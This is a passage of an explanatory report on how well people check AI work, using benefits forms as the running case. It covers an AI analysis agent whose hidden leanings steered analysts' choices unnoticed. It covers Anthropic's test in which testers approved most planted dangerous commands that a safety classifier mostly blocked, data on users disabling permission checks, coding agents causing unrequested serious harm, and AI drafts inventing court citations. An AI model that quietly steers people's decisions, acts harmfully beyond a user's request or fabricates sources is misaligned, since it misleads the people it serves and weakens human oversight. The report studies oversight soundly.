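The coin flips also affected the advice that the board received. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service from the agent's leanings on the four analytical choices alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also had a randomly assigned leaning on the final recommendation, but its effect was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. An agent may therefore have more influence through technical choices early in the work than through its opinion at the end, which is the part a reviewer is most likely to question.

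The trial measures deference, not how often analysts catch errors. Both options were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent had not missed an error. Deference isn't necessarily bias either, because a good argument may have persuaded them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were convinced or just went along. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, compared the result to subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent argued openly and the participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately.

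When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The 15% is weak evidence that people didn't notice the influence, since someone asked to defend a method will usually give the reasons for it and leave out who suggested it. The omission is still a problem for anyone who relies on such explanations, such as a supervisor, because they contain sensible reasons for every choice and little sign that a machine proposed it.

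If many people use the same model, its preferences could also lead them to agree in a way that looks like independent experts reaching the same conclusion. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, lists this among the researchers' warnings. With benefits forms, an assistant that always averaged income over several months could determine how income was counted for thousands of applicants. Each caseworker could give a good reason for averaging, but the results would consistently differ between people with rising wages and people with falling wages.

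The trial has two weaknesses. The cooperative was fictional, so a poor recommendation had no consequences. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The main effect is so large that neither weakness is likely to explain it, but both are reasons to be more careful with the smaller findings.

### The analysts who worked without the agent

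The agent also seems to have improved the work. Eleven other analysts did the task without it. According to IT之家, 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes rather than 65.

Those percentages amount to about six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. More importantly, the researchers did not randomly assign people to work alone. 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen not to use AI. They may have differed from the rest in skill, motivation or comfort with the software, any of which could explain part of the difference. The gap is large enough that the agent probably did help, but it is unclear by how much.

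If it did, telling analysts to ignore the agent would be bad advice, because they would keep their independence on four debatable choices but make more outright mistakes elsewhere. Similarly, a caseworker loses little by letting the assistant copy 30 addresses and amounts, but she may want to decide how to count irregular income before she sees its answer. The researchers make similar proposals, suggesting that the agent could ask for the user's view first or present the best case for both options.

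### Whether expertise protects the reviewer

There is little evidence that agencies could avoid these problems by giving the checking to their most experienced staff. Years of experience were only weakly related to the caseworkers' scores. Among the analysts, neither research experience nor education nor self-rated skill reliably reduced deference, although a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Greek teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology gave the AI's harsh marks the most extra deference. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the differences between groups were often within the margin of error.

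General experience may be the wrong thing to measure. The nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles cover a wide range of programmes, so a caseworker can have ten years in the job without ever having met the rule about children under 22. Knowing the answer to the particular question should protect her, but only partly. Most people could answer the easy questions in the caseworker experiment on their own, yet a wrong suggestion still brought the success rate on those questions down to 30%.

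Expertise may help more by changing how people work with an AI than by making them better at spotting its errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more got through more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test as a result. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study was small and expertise could not be assigned at random. It also suggests that a benefits office that judged staff by the number of forms they completed would rank its most careful reviewers near the bottom.

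## Comparisons of AI alone, a person alone and the two together

To learn whether careful review is worth the time, an agency has to compare the final errors and the minutes spent under three arrangements: the AI fills in and submits the form by itself (auto-submit), a person fills it in unaided, or a person reviews the AI's suggestions. A high catch rate alone doesn't show this, and counting completed forms penalises careful reviewers.

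Leaving out one of the three conditions can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier worked example, the weaker AI made 2 errors on a 40-field form, and a ten-minute review cut them to 1.18. If a caseworker working alone would take 40 minutes and make 3 errors, reviewing the AI's form is both faster and more accurate than working alone. Compared with auto-submit, review removes 0.82 errors in ten minutes, or about 12 minutes per error.

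The better AI makes 0.2 errors when nobody checks it, and 0.54 remain when a person reviews its work. A study that compared reviewed forms only with unaided ones would miss this difference and report an even greater success. Such a study can show whether caseworkers should use the AI, but it would need an AI-alone arm to show whether anyone should check it.

### Data extraction for systematic reviews

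The closest research to form filling comes from systematic reviews, which gather and combine the results of studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. Someone has to read each study and fill in a structured form with details such as the number of participants, the doses and the outcomes. As on Walker's application, most answers are somewhere in the documents and a few need interpretation.

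Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods of data extraction within six ongoing reviews. In one arm, people extracted the data in the usual way. In the other, a version of Anthropic's Claude filled in the form and a person verified it. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced an answer judged 9,341 items from 63 studies.

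The error rate was 9.0% for the verified AI entries and 11.0% for the human-only entries, or roughly 13 and 16 errors per study of about 148 items. The rates of major errors were nearly the same, at 2.5% and 2.7%, or about four per study. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

Missing items, like the blank field for the daughter's earnings, were the most common error in both arms. About 99% of the values entered with either method were correct, but the AI-assisted method found only 89.4% of the items it should have, and people alone found 86.5%.

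The exact error rates depend partly on the adjudicators' judgement. The two methods gave different answers on 22.8% of items, which is more than their error rates added together, so the adjudicators must sometimes have accepted two different answers as correct.

The comparison had only two arms, so it can't show what the verifiers contributed. They would have reduced errors if Claude alone had been wrong on 15% of items, but added errors if it had been wrong on 6%. Claude was tested alone earlier, but its 3.8% error rate in that test isn't comparable with the 9.0%. According to training slides from Cochrane, an international network that produces reviews of medical evidence, Claude got 6 of 160 items wrong, missing four, inventing one and making a rounding error in another. According to slides on the same project from the EPPI Centre, a research centre in London, this test used well-written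 reports of drug trials under controlled conditions. Only three items were missing from the reports, so the model had few opportunities to invent an answer where none existed.

Several other studies fill in different parts of the three-way comparison:

- Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, tested a model on 20 articles about cancer treatments.
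- *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* covers two health reviews.
- Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, had two people extract data with and without LEADS, a model trained for this work.
- Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, tested Claude alone on reports of randomised trials.
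- *Real-World Application of an AI-Assisted Digital Workflow for Clinical Observational Data Collection* describes a pilot in Indian dermatology clinics, where doctors completed a 41-field form, almost the length of Walker's.

| Study | Person alone | Person and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 11.0% wrong | 9.0% wrong; 41 minutes faster per study | Not compared |
| Kasireddy and colleagues | About 240 minutes per article | 64.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes; 1.8% of entries wrong, 3.4% of items missed |
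| *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT* | About 36 minutes per study | Under 14 minutes | 27 seconds; agreed with people on about 90% of items |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | 20% wrong; 114 seconds per task | 15% wrong; 83 seconds | Tested separately |
| Liu and colleagues | Not compared | Not compared | 5.2% wrong; 89 seconds per trial |
| Dermatology pilot | 8.5% wrong; 24.4 minutes per form | 2.4% wrong; 7.5 minutes | Not compared |

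No row has comparable error rates in all three columns. The times are more complete, and checking takes up nearly all of the time in the combined workflow. In Kasireddy and colleagues' study, the model took four and a half minutes and verification added an hour. The combined method was still almost three hours faster than extraction by hand, but it was much slower than auto-submit, which skips verification.

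An hour may also be too short for a full check. The model extracted 117,889 data points. If they all came from the 20 test articles, verifiers had about 0.6 seconds for each and must have sampled them or scanned them in blocks.

The AI-alone error rates may be too high, because some of these studies scored the AI against human extractions. A correct AI answer counted as an error if the human answer was wrong. The effect could be large, since people working alone were wrong on 11% of items in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. According to the Cochrane slides, Claude found several minor mistakes in the human data.

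The dermatology pilot's results look the most encouraging for benefits forms, with errors falling from about 3.5 per form to one. But people using the older method wrote on paper and then typed everything in, so some of the gain probably came from no longer writing on paper first. The pilot's statistics are also hard to reconcile, because it reports 252 fewer errors with AI but its paired test counts just eight cases in which an error appeared only on paper.

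There is also at least one randomised trial. Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, says that its extraction tool invented values in 1.0% of 5,100 data points, matching experienced human reviewers. This compares AI alone with people alone and covers only invented values, whereas most of the errors in Gartlehner and colleagues' study were omissions.

### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers who pool such experiments call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either one alone.

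In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them on AI that predates language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that pairs of a person and an AI beat people working alone on average, but did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The pairs did best when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, involving a person often lowered performance. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between options, such as diagnoses. Results were significantly better on tasks in which people created something, such as a piece of writing.

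Filling in a benefits form is mostly a decision task, because most fields have one right answer. A person can add a good sentence to an AI's draft letter and keep everything useful in it, but any change to a correct income figure makes it wrong.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI and found much the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The figures below are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the average score was half a standard deviation higher.

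| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of person and AI (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

There is much less evidence for the second row. The 2026 analysis has 1,955 results for augmentation but only 171 for synergy, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Removing outlying experiments shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The benchmark is also slightly too high, because the better score between the person alone and the AI alone may be partly due to luck.

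A negative synergy figure supports auto-submit only if the AI alone did better than the person alone. If the person did better, it suggests doing without the AI. In the 2026 data, the AI alone significantly outperformed people on decision tasks and was about level with them on creative ones, so for form-like work the figure more likely favours letting the AI work alone. But results varied enormously between experiments, and an average over diagnosis, programming and essay writing is a poor guide to any particular benefits office.

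Some pairs do outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o solved 71% of the test problems alone, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that solved 39% alone, raised them by 16. People's final answers didn't simply follow the AI's, so they were contributing something of their own. GPT-4o failed on 29% of the problems, which left people more room to contribute than a caseworker would have with a good form filler.

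Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that results also improve when the AI gives explanations and people are told afterwards whether they were right. Both findings come from comparing experiments that may have differed in other ways too.

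AutoAnalysis is itself an example of data extraction with almost no human review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the papers and recorded their results, and a model from Anthropic audited a sample. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked small samples themselves and warn that different models may make the same mistakes.

Evidence from clinics is sparser. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. The three that measured time showed no overall saving. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using the AI did not always beat it. For paperwork, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, includes just 11 in which staff signed off an AI's drafts or codes.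 Four measured output quality and three measured efficiency. Most of the others asked staff what they thought of the tool, which can't show whether the sign-off improved anything.

### Assigning each case to a person or to the AI

If people and AI combine badly, it may be better to give each case wholly to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues argued this from an experiment that compared AI alone, radiologists alone and the two together. It involved 227 radiologists and 324 past patients, and the AI was an image classifier from 2019 that was given only the chest X-ray.

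The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of these radiologists, but did not help them on average. The radiologists did better with the AI's help when its predictions were very confident and worse when its predictions were uncertain. They took about as long with its help as without it.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. For every level of AI confidence, they compared the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the radiologist with AI, and chose whichever had the lowest cost:

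cost of a case = (harm from expected errors) + (cost of the radiologist's time)

Seeing the AI's prediction would never hurt a radiologist who combined it perfectly with their own information. The best policy would then be to let the AI decide the clear cases and send the rest to a radiologist who could see its prediction. Real radiologists combined the information badly, so the calculated best policy was to assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction, and few to the two together. Training could change this policy, because many more cases would have gone to the two together if radiologists had weighed the prediction correctly.

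This policy was calculated from experimental data and was not tested in a clinic. The standard of correctness was the average opinion of five specialists. The AI was also much more limited than current models, which can read both a patient's notes and an X-ray. Reading the notes would remove part of the radiologists' advantage, since the clinical history was what improved their diagnoses.

The principle applies quite well to forms, because an agency can assign individual fields, rather than whole cases, to the AI or the person. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), a test of language models on data extraction, proposes matching the degree of automation to the type of field. On Walker's form, the AI could copy names, addresses and amounts without anyone rechecking them, while the caseworker worked out the household size without seeing the AI's answer of 2. She would still submit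 the form herself, so the design would still be no-auto-submit even though nobody had reviewed some of the fields.

Assigning fields by type seems safer here than assigning them by the AI's confidence. An assistant that doesn't know about the daughter may be confident that the household has two members, so a rule that sent only doubtful fields to the caseworker would skip the one where she had most to add. But assigning by type can miss unusual errors in easy fields. The swapped digits in Walker's income would go through unless a program compared the figure with the payslip or the agency treated income as too important to leave unchecked.

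### Accuracy is not the only purpose

The usual reply to results like these is that accuracy isn't the only reason for people to make decisions. These error rates don't measure consent or accountability, two of the reasons given earlier for having a person submit the form. They also don't measure a patient's reasonable wish to have a doctor make a diagnosis and explain it.

I think the reply succeeds against auto-submit, but it supports less checking than its defenders often assume.

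To consent, Walker needs to know what the form is, who will receive it and what it asks for. She can learn this in a minute or two from a short summary and a clear question, whereas comparing 40 fields with the documents takes ten minutes and adds nothing to her consent.

Accountability is harder to separate from checking. If Walker has to repay money because of a wrong value, it seems unfair to tell her that the form is more accurate when she leaves it unchanged. She has a claim to see and correct what she signs, even if people in her position add more errors than they remove. But an agency could let her do both without making her liable for fields it advised her not to recheck.

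The three-way comparison is still useful to someone who values human decisions for their own sake, because it measures the time and errors that human review adds. With the better AI in the worked example, a full review takes ten minutes and adds 0.34 errors per form. An agency might accept that for a decision to stop someone's benefits, where the person affected may want a human to have considered the case, but it would be harder to defend for a change of address.

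## Approval records and planted-error tests in systems already in use

Some offices now use AI to fill in real benefit applications, though none of the experiments so far took place in one. In other workplaces, too, people approve or reject an AI's output as part of their normal job. Records from these workplaces are mostly counts of approvals, edits or known failures. Calculating a catch rate also requires knowing which suggestions were wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors.

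### Nava's assistant in Riverside County

Nava Labs developed its Form-Filling Assistant with Amplifi, a technology nonprofit, and the Riverside County Children and Families Commission in California. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) describes the steps. The caseworker gives the agent a client's name and the web address of an application. The agent searches the county's case management system and other databases, works out what information each field requires, and enters the matching data. It then lists the fields it couldn't complete, and the caseworker takes over.

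The agent could have submitted the form too. Nava Labs' *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* explains that the final step belongs to the caseworker and the client, "to preserve trust and accountability". Nava's product manager also mentioned a practical reason at a webinar: many application sites use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep software out. Nava also doesn't let the agent decide whether anyone is eligible, although it can raise a doubt, for example about a man over 70 who is applying for pregnancy-related support.

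The source labels on AI-filled fields show whether a value came directly from a record or the AI inferred it, and explain the inferences. Nava Labs writes of the project that the caseworker "approves every step", but under the design guide the caseworker approves most values only as part of one summary at the end.

On Walker's form, these labels would help with some errors more than others. The 2 for household size would probably be labeled as an inference, so the caseworker would know to check it. But the $1,840 would be labeled as a value from the payslip, even though the software misread it, and a caseworker who concentrated on the inferences would overlook it.

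Caseworkers caught an error in an early version of the agent, which had answered "No" to the question of whether a client was homeless because the client had a mailing address on file. They told Nava that this was a bad assumption, since people can receive post at an address where they don't live. This is encouraging because participants in the experiments usually missed errors like this one, where the wrong value looked plausible and nothing on the screen contradicted it. But one example doesn't show how many errors caseworkers missed. If the agent had made the same mistake on ten forms and caseworkers had noticed it on two, Nava could have given the same account, because nobody would have recorded the other eight.

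Nava planned a four-month pilot of its AI assistant with 20 frontline staff, from February to June 2026. In March, Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* reported that about a dozen were using it to fill in applications with real families. Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications*, a summary of an earlier conference session, listed accuracy and appropriate oversight among the things the team would evaluate. Nava Labs (2026) said it would present a baseline survey and usability test findings at an online event in March.

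Nava Labs (2026) scheduled an online presentation of the pilot's results for 27 August, but the announcement contains no figures. In early December, Nava's *Artificial intelligence*, a list of its work on the subject, included that event but no written report. The published evidence consists of staff comments on time and satisfaction. In usability tests, caseworkers reported large time savings, and one practitioner said at the March event that the tool left more time for talking to clients. Nava has published no count of the errors that caseworkers caught or missed.

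Nava counts how often caseworkers press "Stop" or "Take control" and treats the counts as signals of trust and accuracy. These signals are weak because, as Nava Labs observed, a caseworker may pause the agent when the client asks a question. They are also weak because a caseworker who overlooks swapped digits presses neither button, so the session looks like a success.

A better measure seems possible because the software records its browser sessions. Nava could compare what the agent entered with what the caseworker submitted and count every edit. To find the errors that nobody edited, it would need a second caseworker to check a sample independently. Nava Labs has experience measuring this kind of failure, since it took part in the experiment that gave 125 caseworkers right and wrong chatbot suggestions.

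### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic has much more data, but it is about programmers. Its tool Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a prompt before any action that needs the user's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company suggests that many users click by reflex.

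The approval rate can't show whether users check prompts carefully. If users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts, the approval rate is 97% however well they chose which to refuse. If 30 of the commands were dangerous, users may have refused exactly those 30. If five were dangerous, users may have refused all five and 25 safe ones, or refused 30 safe ones and approved all five dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them.

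Users' settings are better evidence that people dislike the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. With these settings, commands ran without the user reviewing them. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still allowed to appear.

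Claude also asks the same users to approve plans, which set out what it intends to do on a task, and they reject 39% of them. Programmers therefore don't approve everything they see. The 39% doesn't establish that people review better when they get one meaningful question instead of dozens of small ones, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a programmer may reject a sound one after a change of mind about what to build. Like the 97%, it doesn't measure errors caught. If people do review better with one meaningful question, the summary at the end of Nava's form would be a better place for review than a prompt for every field.

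### The planted command

Anthropic also ran a test that measured a catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

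Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, where a classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). The rest of the table follows from Anthropic's counts of the commands that only the person or only the classifier stopped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
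|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. Of the 116 commands it let through, they refused six. If a refusal by either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers might have added more if they had seen only the few commands that the classifier found doubtful, but Anthropic didn't test that arrangement.

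Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the research on vigilance and rare targets. Walker's form might require 36 prompts, nearly three-quarters of that 50.

Tiredness can't be the main problem, though, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. The size of the later fall is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, and people who click without reading would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read.

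### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

With more than 1,000 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The artificial setting is a bigger concern, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little reason to protect files they knew belonged to a study. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably refuse more often. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

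Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier stopped, but not how many safe ones they stopped, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode is not that strict, since at Gusto, one of the companies that use it, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. But that figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were right. The comparison also favors the classifier, because the planted commands were "clearly dangerous" ones, which it is designed to block.

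The company also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and auto mode lets the agent run for longer without a person. Business customers who adopted it proposed about 25% more code changes. This interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it doesn't make the test wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design choices to explain.

Anthropic's second comparison uses real work from May and June 2026, but it is weaker evidence. It covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

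Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Mistakes by the grading model could also distort the comparison, but only if it made more of them for one mode than for the other.

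### Anthropic's new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Large organisations got more time to decide. In auto mode, a classifier can block actions. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

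The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change with reservations in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm. Nava similarly built an agent that can't submit.

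Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers rely on, even though people in one test missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice could still be right, because a programmer checking one important change expects trouble and has time to look for it, whereas the people in the test met the dangerous command in the middle of other work. But the test didn't measure how well people do when they expect trouble and have time to look.

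A caseworker's final review falls somewhere between the two. She checks one form at one time, and checking is her task rather than an interruption to it. But she has no particular reason to expect an error, and errors in a form are much less obvious than a dangerous command.

### False alarms for exam proctors

Duolingo, the language-learning company, planted errors in its reviewers' everyday work without telling them. It runs an online English test whose scores can matter a great deal to test takers. After each test, a trained proctor watches the recording. An AI model also analyses the test taker's typing rhythm for signs of "copy-typing", which means copying out a text instead of composing one. The model's alert takes effect only if a proctor accepts it. The proctor is supposed to look for independent evidence in the recording and reject the alert if there is none.

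In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached false cheating alerts to 170 old sessions that the model had not flagged and in which proctors had found no misconduct, then mixed these sessions in with real ones. The test takers already had their certified scores, so an accepted false alert couldn't hurt them. Proctors rejected 50% of the false alerts and upheld the rest.

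Duolingo then changed its instructions to proctors. The original guidelines listed "irregular typing patterns" as a suspicious behaviour. Because the AI's alerts were for unusual typing, this may have encouraged proctors to treat an alert as its own evidence. The new guidelines dropped that item, added the presence of an outside source of text, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour. In a second test of another 170 sessions a few months later, proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts.

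| Alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All false alerts | 50% | 71% |
| False alerts, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| False alerts, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| False alerts, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Real alerts | 9% | 13% |

Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld about four in five false accusations against Chinese test takers and about one in three against Western (American, Canadian or French) ones. Each group had at most 30 people in each test, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between Chinese and Western test takers in the first test is too large to be chance. In the second test, that gap was no longer statistically significant, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers was. Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may play a part, since 70% of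 the proctors are in the Americas or Europe. An average catch rate can therefore hide much worse checking for some people. A benefits agency that tested its caseworkers would need to compare catch rates across groups of applicants, such as households with unfamiliar living arrangements.

Under the revised guidelines, proctors also rejected more of the real alerts, 13% instead of 9%. Belzak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which some cheats may have escaped, but nobody knows which real alerts were correct. If 18% of them were false alarms, and proctors rejected those at the same rate as the planted ones while accepting every correct alert, they would have rejected 9% of real alerts under the old guidelines and 13% under the new. The whole rise could therefore be false alarms that proctors were right to reject. It could also include some missed cheating, because real false alarms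 may look more suspicious than planted ones and be harder to reject.

The two tests used different sessions several months apart, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the improvement. The proctors were still useful. Duolingo estimates that its model flags about 1% of people who aren't copy-typing, so acting on every alert would falsely accuse about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest test takers. If proctors rejected these false alerts as often as they rejected the planted ones, the number would fall to about 500 under the old guidelines and 290 under the new.

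The proctors did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because their job was to judge alerts and they had the recording to check them against. But noticing a false accusation is very different from noticing a dangerous command, so the two catch rates don't measure how much those advantages helped. A benefits office could adopt Duolingo's method more easily than it could apply Duolingo's numbers to its own work. It could plant errors in closed applications and put those applications back in the review queue, where no family would lose money if a caseworker missed an error.

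### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers who use AI to draft court filings also have to review a machine's work before they submit it. The drafts sometimes cite cases that don't exist, and these citations keep reaching judges even though lawyers answer to the court for what they sign. This should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can look up each case in a legal database.

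Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about them. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in it on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

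In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. The judges wrote that they would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June, another appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also said that an early admission might have led to a lighter penalty. The size of a penalty therefore reflects both how badly the lawyers checked and how they behaved once the court had found the error.

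The output of specialised tools still needs checking. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using an AI product from Westlaw, a leading legal research service, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

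These cases show that a signature and the threat of a penalty don't guarantee that a lawyer will make even an easy check. They can't show how often lawyers fail to make it, because that requires knowing how many AI drafts contained an invented citation before a lawyer reviewed them. If 361 such drafts got through in 2026, lawyers caught 64% of them if there were 1,000 in total, but 99.6% if there were 100,000.

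The count of 361 leaves out some failures. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and warns that the database "does not track the (necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations". It omits false citations that neither the judge nor the other side looked up. More lawyers may be using AI, and judges may be checking more often now that they know what to look for, so the rise since 2024 doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless.

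A wrong value on a benefits form is less likely to come to light this way, because no opposing lawyer is looking for it. But state auditors review a random sample of SNAP cases whether or not anyone has complained, a check that courts lack. An agency that kept the AI's original entries could compare them with what the caseworker submitted and what the auditor found. This would reveal the errors caseworkers caught and some of those they missed, each as a share of a known number of forms.

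## Trials of review screens designed to improve checking

Once an agency knows which errors its caseworkers miss, it can try changing the review screen. Researchers have tested screens that highlight doubtful passages, hide the AI's answer until the person has given their own, or show sources and explanations. Most of these tests used quiz questions, diagnoses or drafted text instead of forms. Several changes mainly made people accept more or fewer suggestions, whether or not the suggestions were right.

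### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlights direct the reviewer's attention to the places where errors seem most likely. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the test closest to ordinary office work, held at the consulting firm Accenture. Business researchers at the firm wrote two summaries of companies, using ChatGPT drafts that contained errors and omissions. One group saw plain drafts. Another saw likely errors highlighted in orange and a list of missing facts in blue. A third saw all of this, plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and other sources. The experimenters assigned people to groups at random and let them look anything up.

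People with plain drafts noticed 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for people with two colours and 48% for people with three. The plain group also missed more errors, 31% more in the first task and 10% more in the second. People with three colours took 43% longer than the plain group on the first task and 61% longer on the second, while people with two colours did not take significantly longer.

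The result for omissions is encouraging, because Walker's caseworker missed an unmarked blank field. But people helped produce the highlights, so the highlights were probably better than software alone could produce. The experimenters also deliberately left some errors unhighlighted, and the article does not separately report how often participants caught them.

That missing figure matters because an unmarked value can look as if the software has cleared it, and because time spent on marked values leaves less for the others. Suppose a caseworker catches 60% of errors on a plain screen and 90% of marked errors. If the software marks 80% of the errors, she catches at least 72% overall, even if she ignores the unmarked values. If it marks only half, she must also catch 30% of the unmarked errors to match the plain screen. The errors the software doesn't mark may also be the hardest to catch,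 such as an error in the household size.

A language model's own uncertainty seems to be a poor guide to what a review screen should highlight. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Shading each word according to the model's uncertainty raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but didn't improve accuracy. People who saw the answer split into separate claims, each with an uncertainty score, opened fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because the display felt like a check. Accuracy didn't improve in this group or in one that saw a single overall score.

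Villavicencio and colleagues point out that models are often overconfident when they are wrong. A form filler could avoid this problem for some fields by not relying on the model's confidence to decide what to mark. For example, a simple program could mark the rent field when the caseworker has uploaded a newer lease.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

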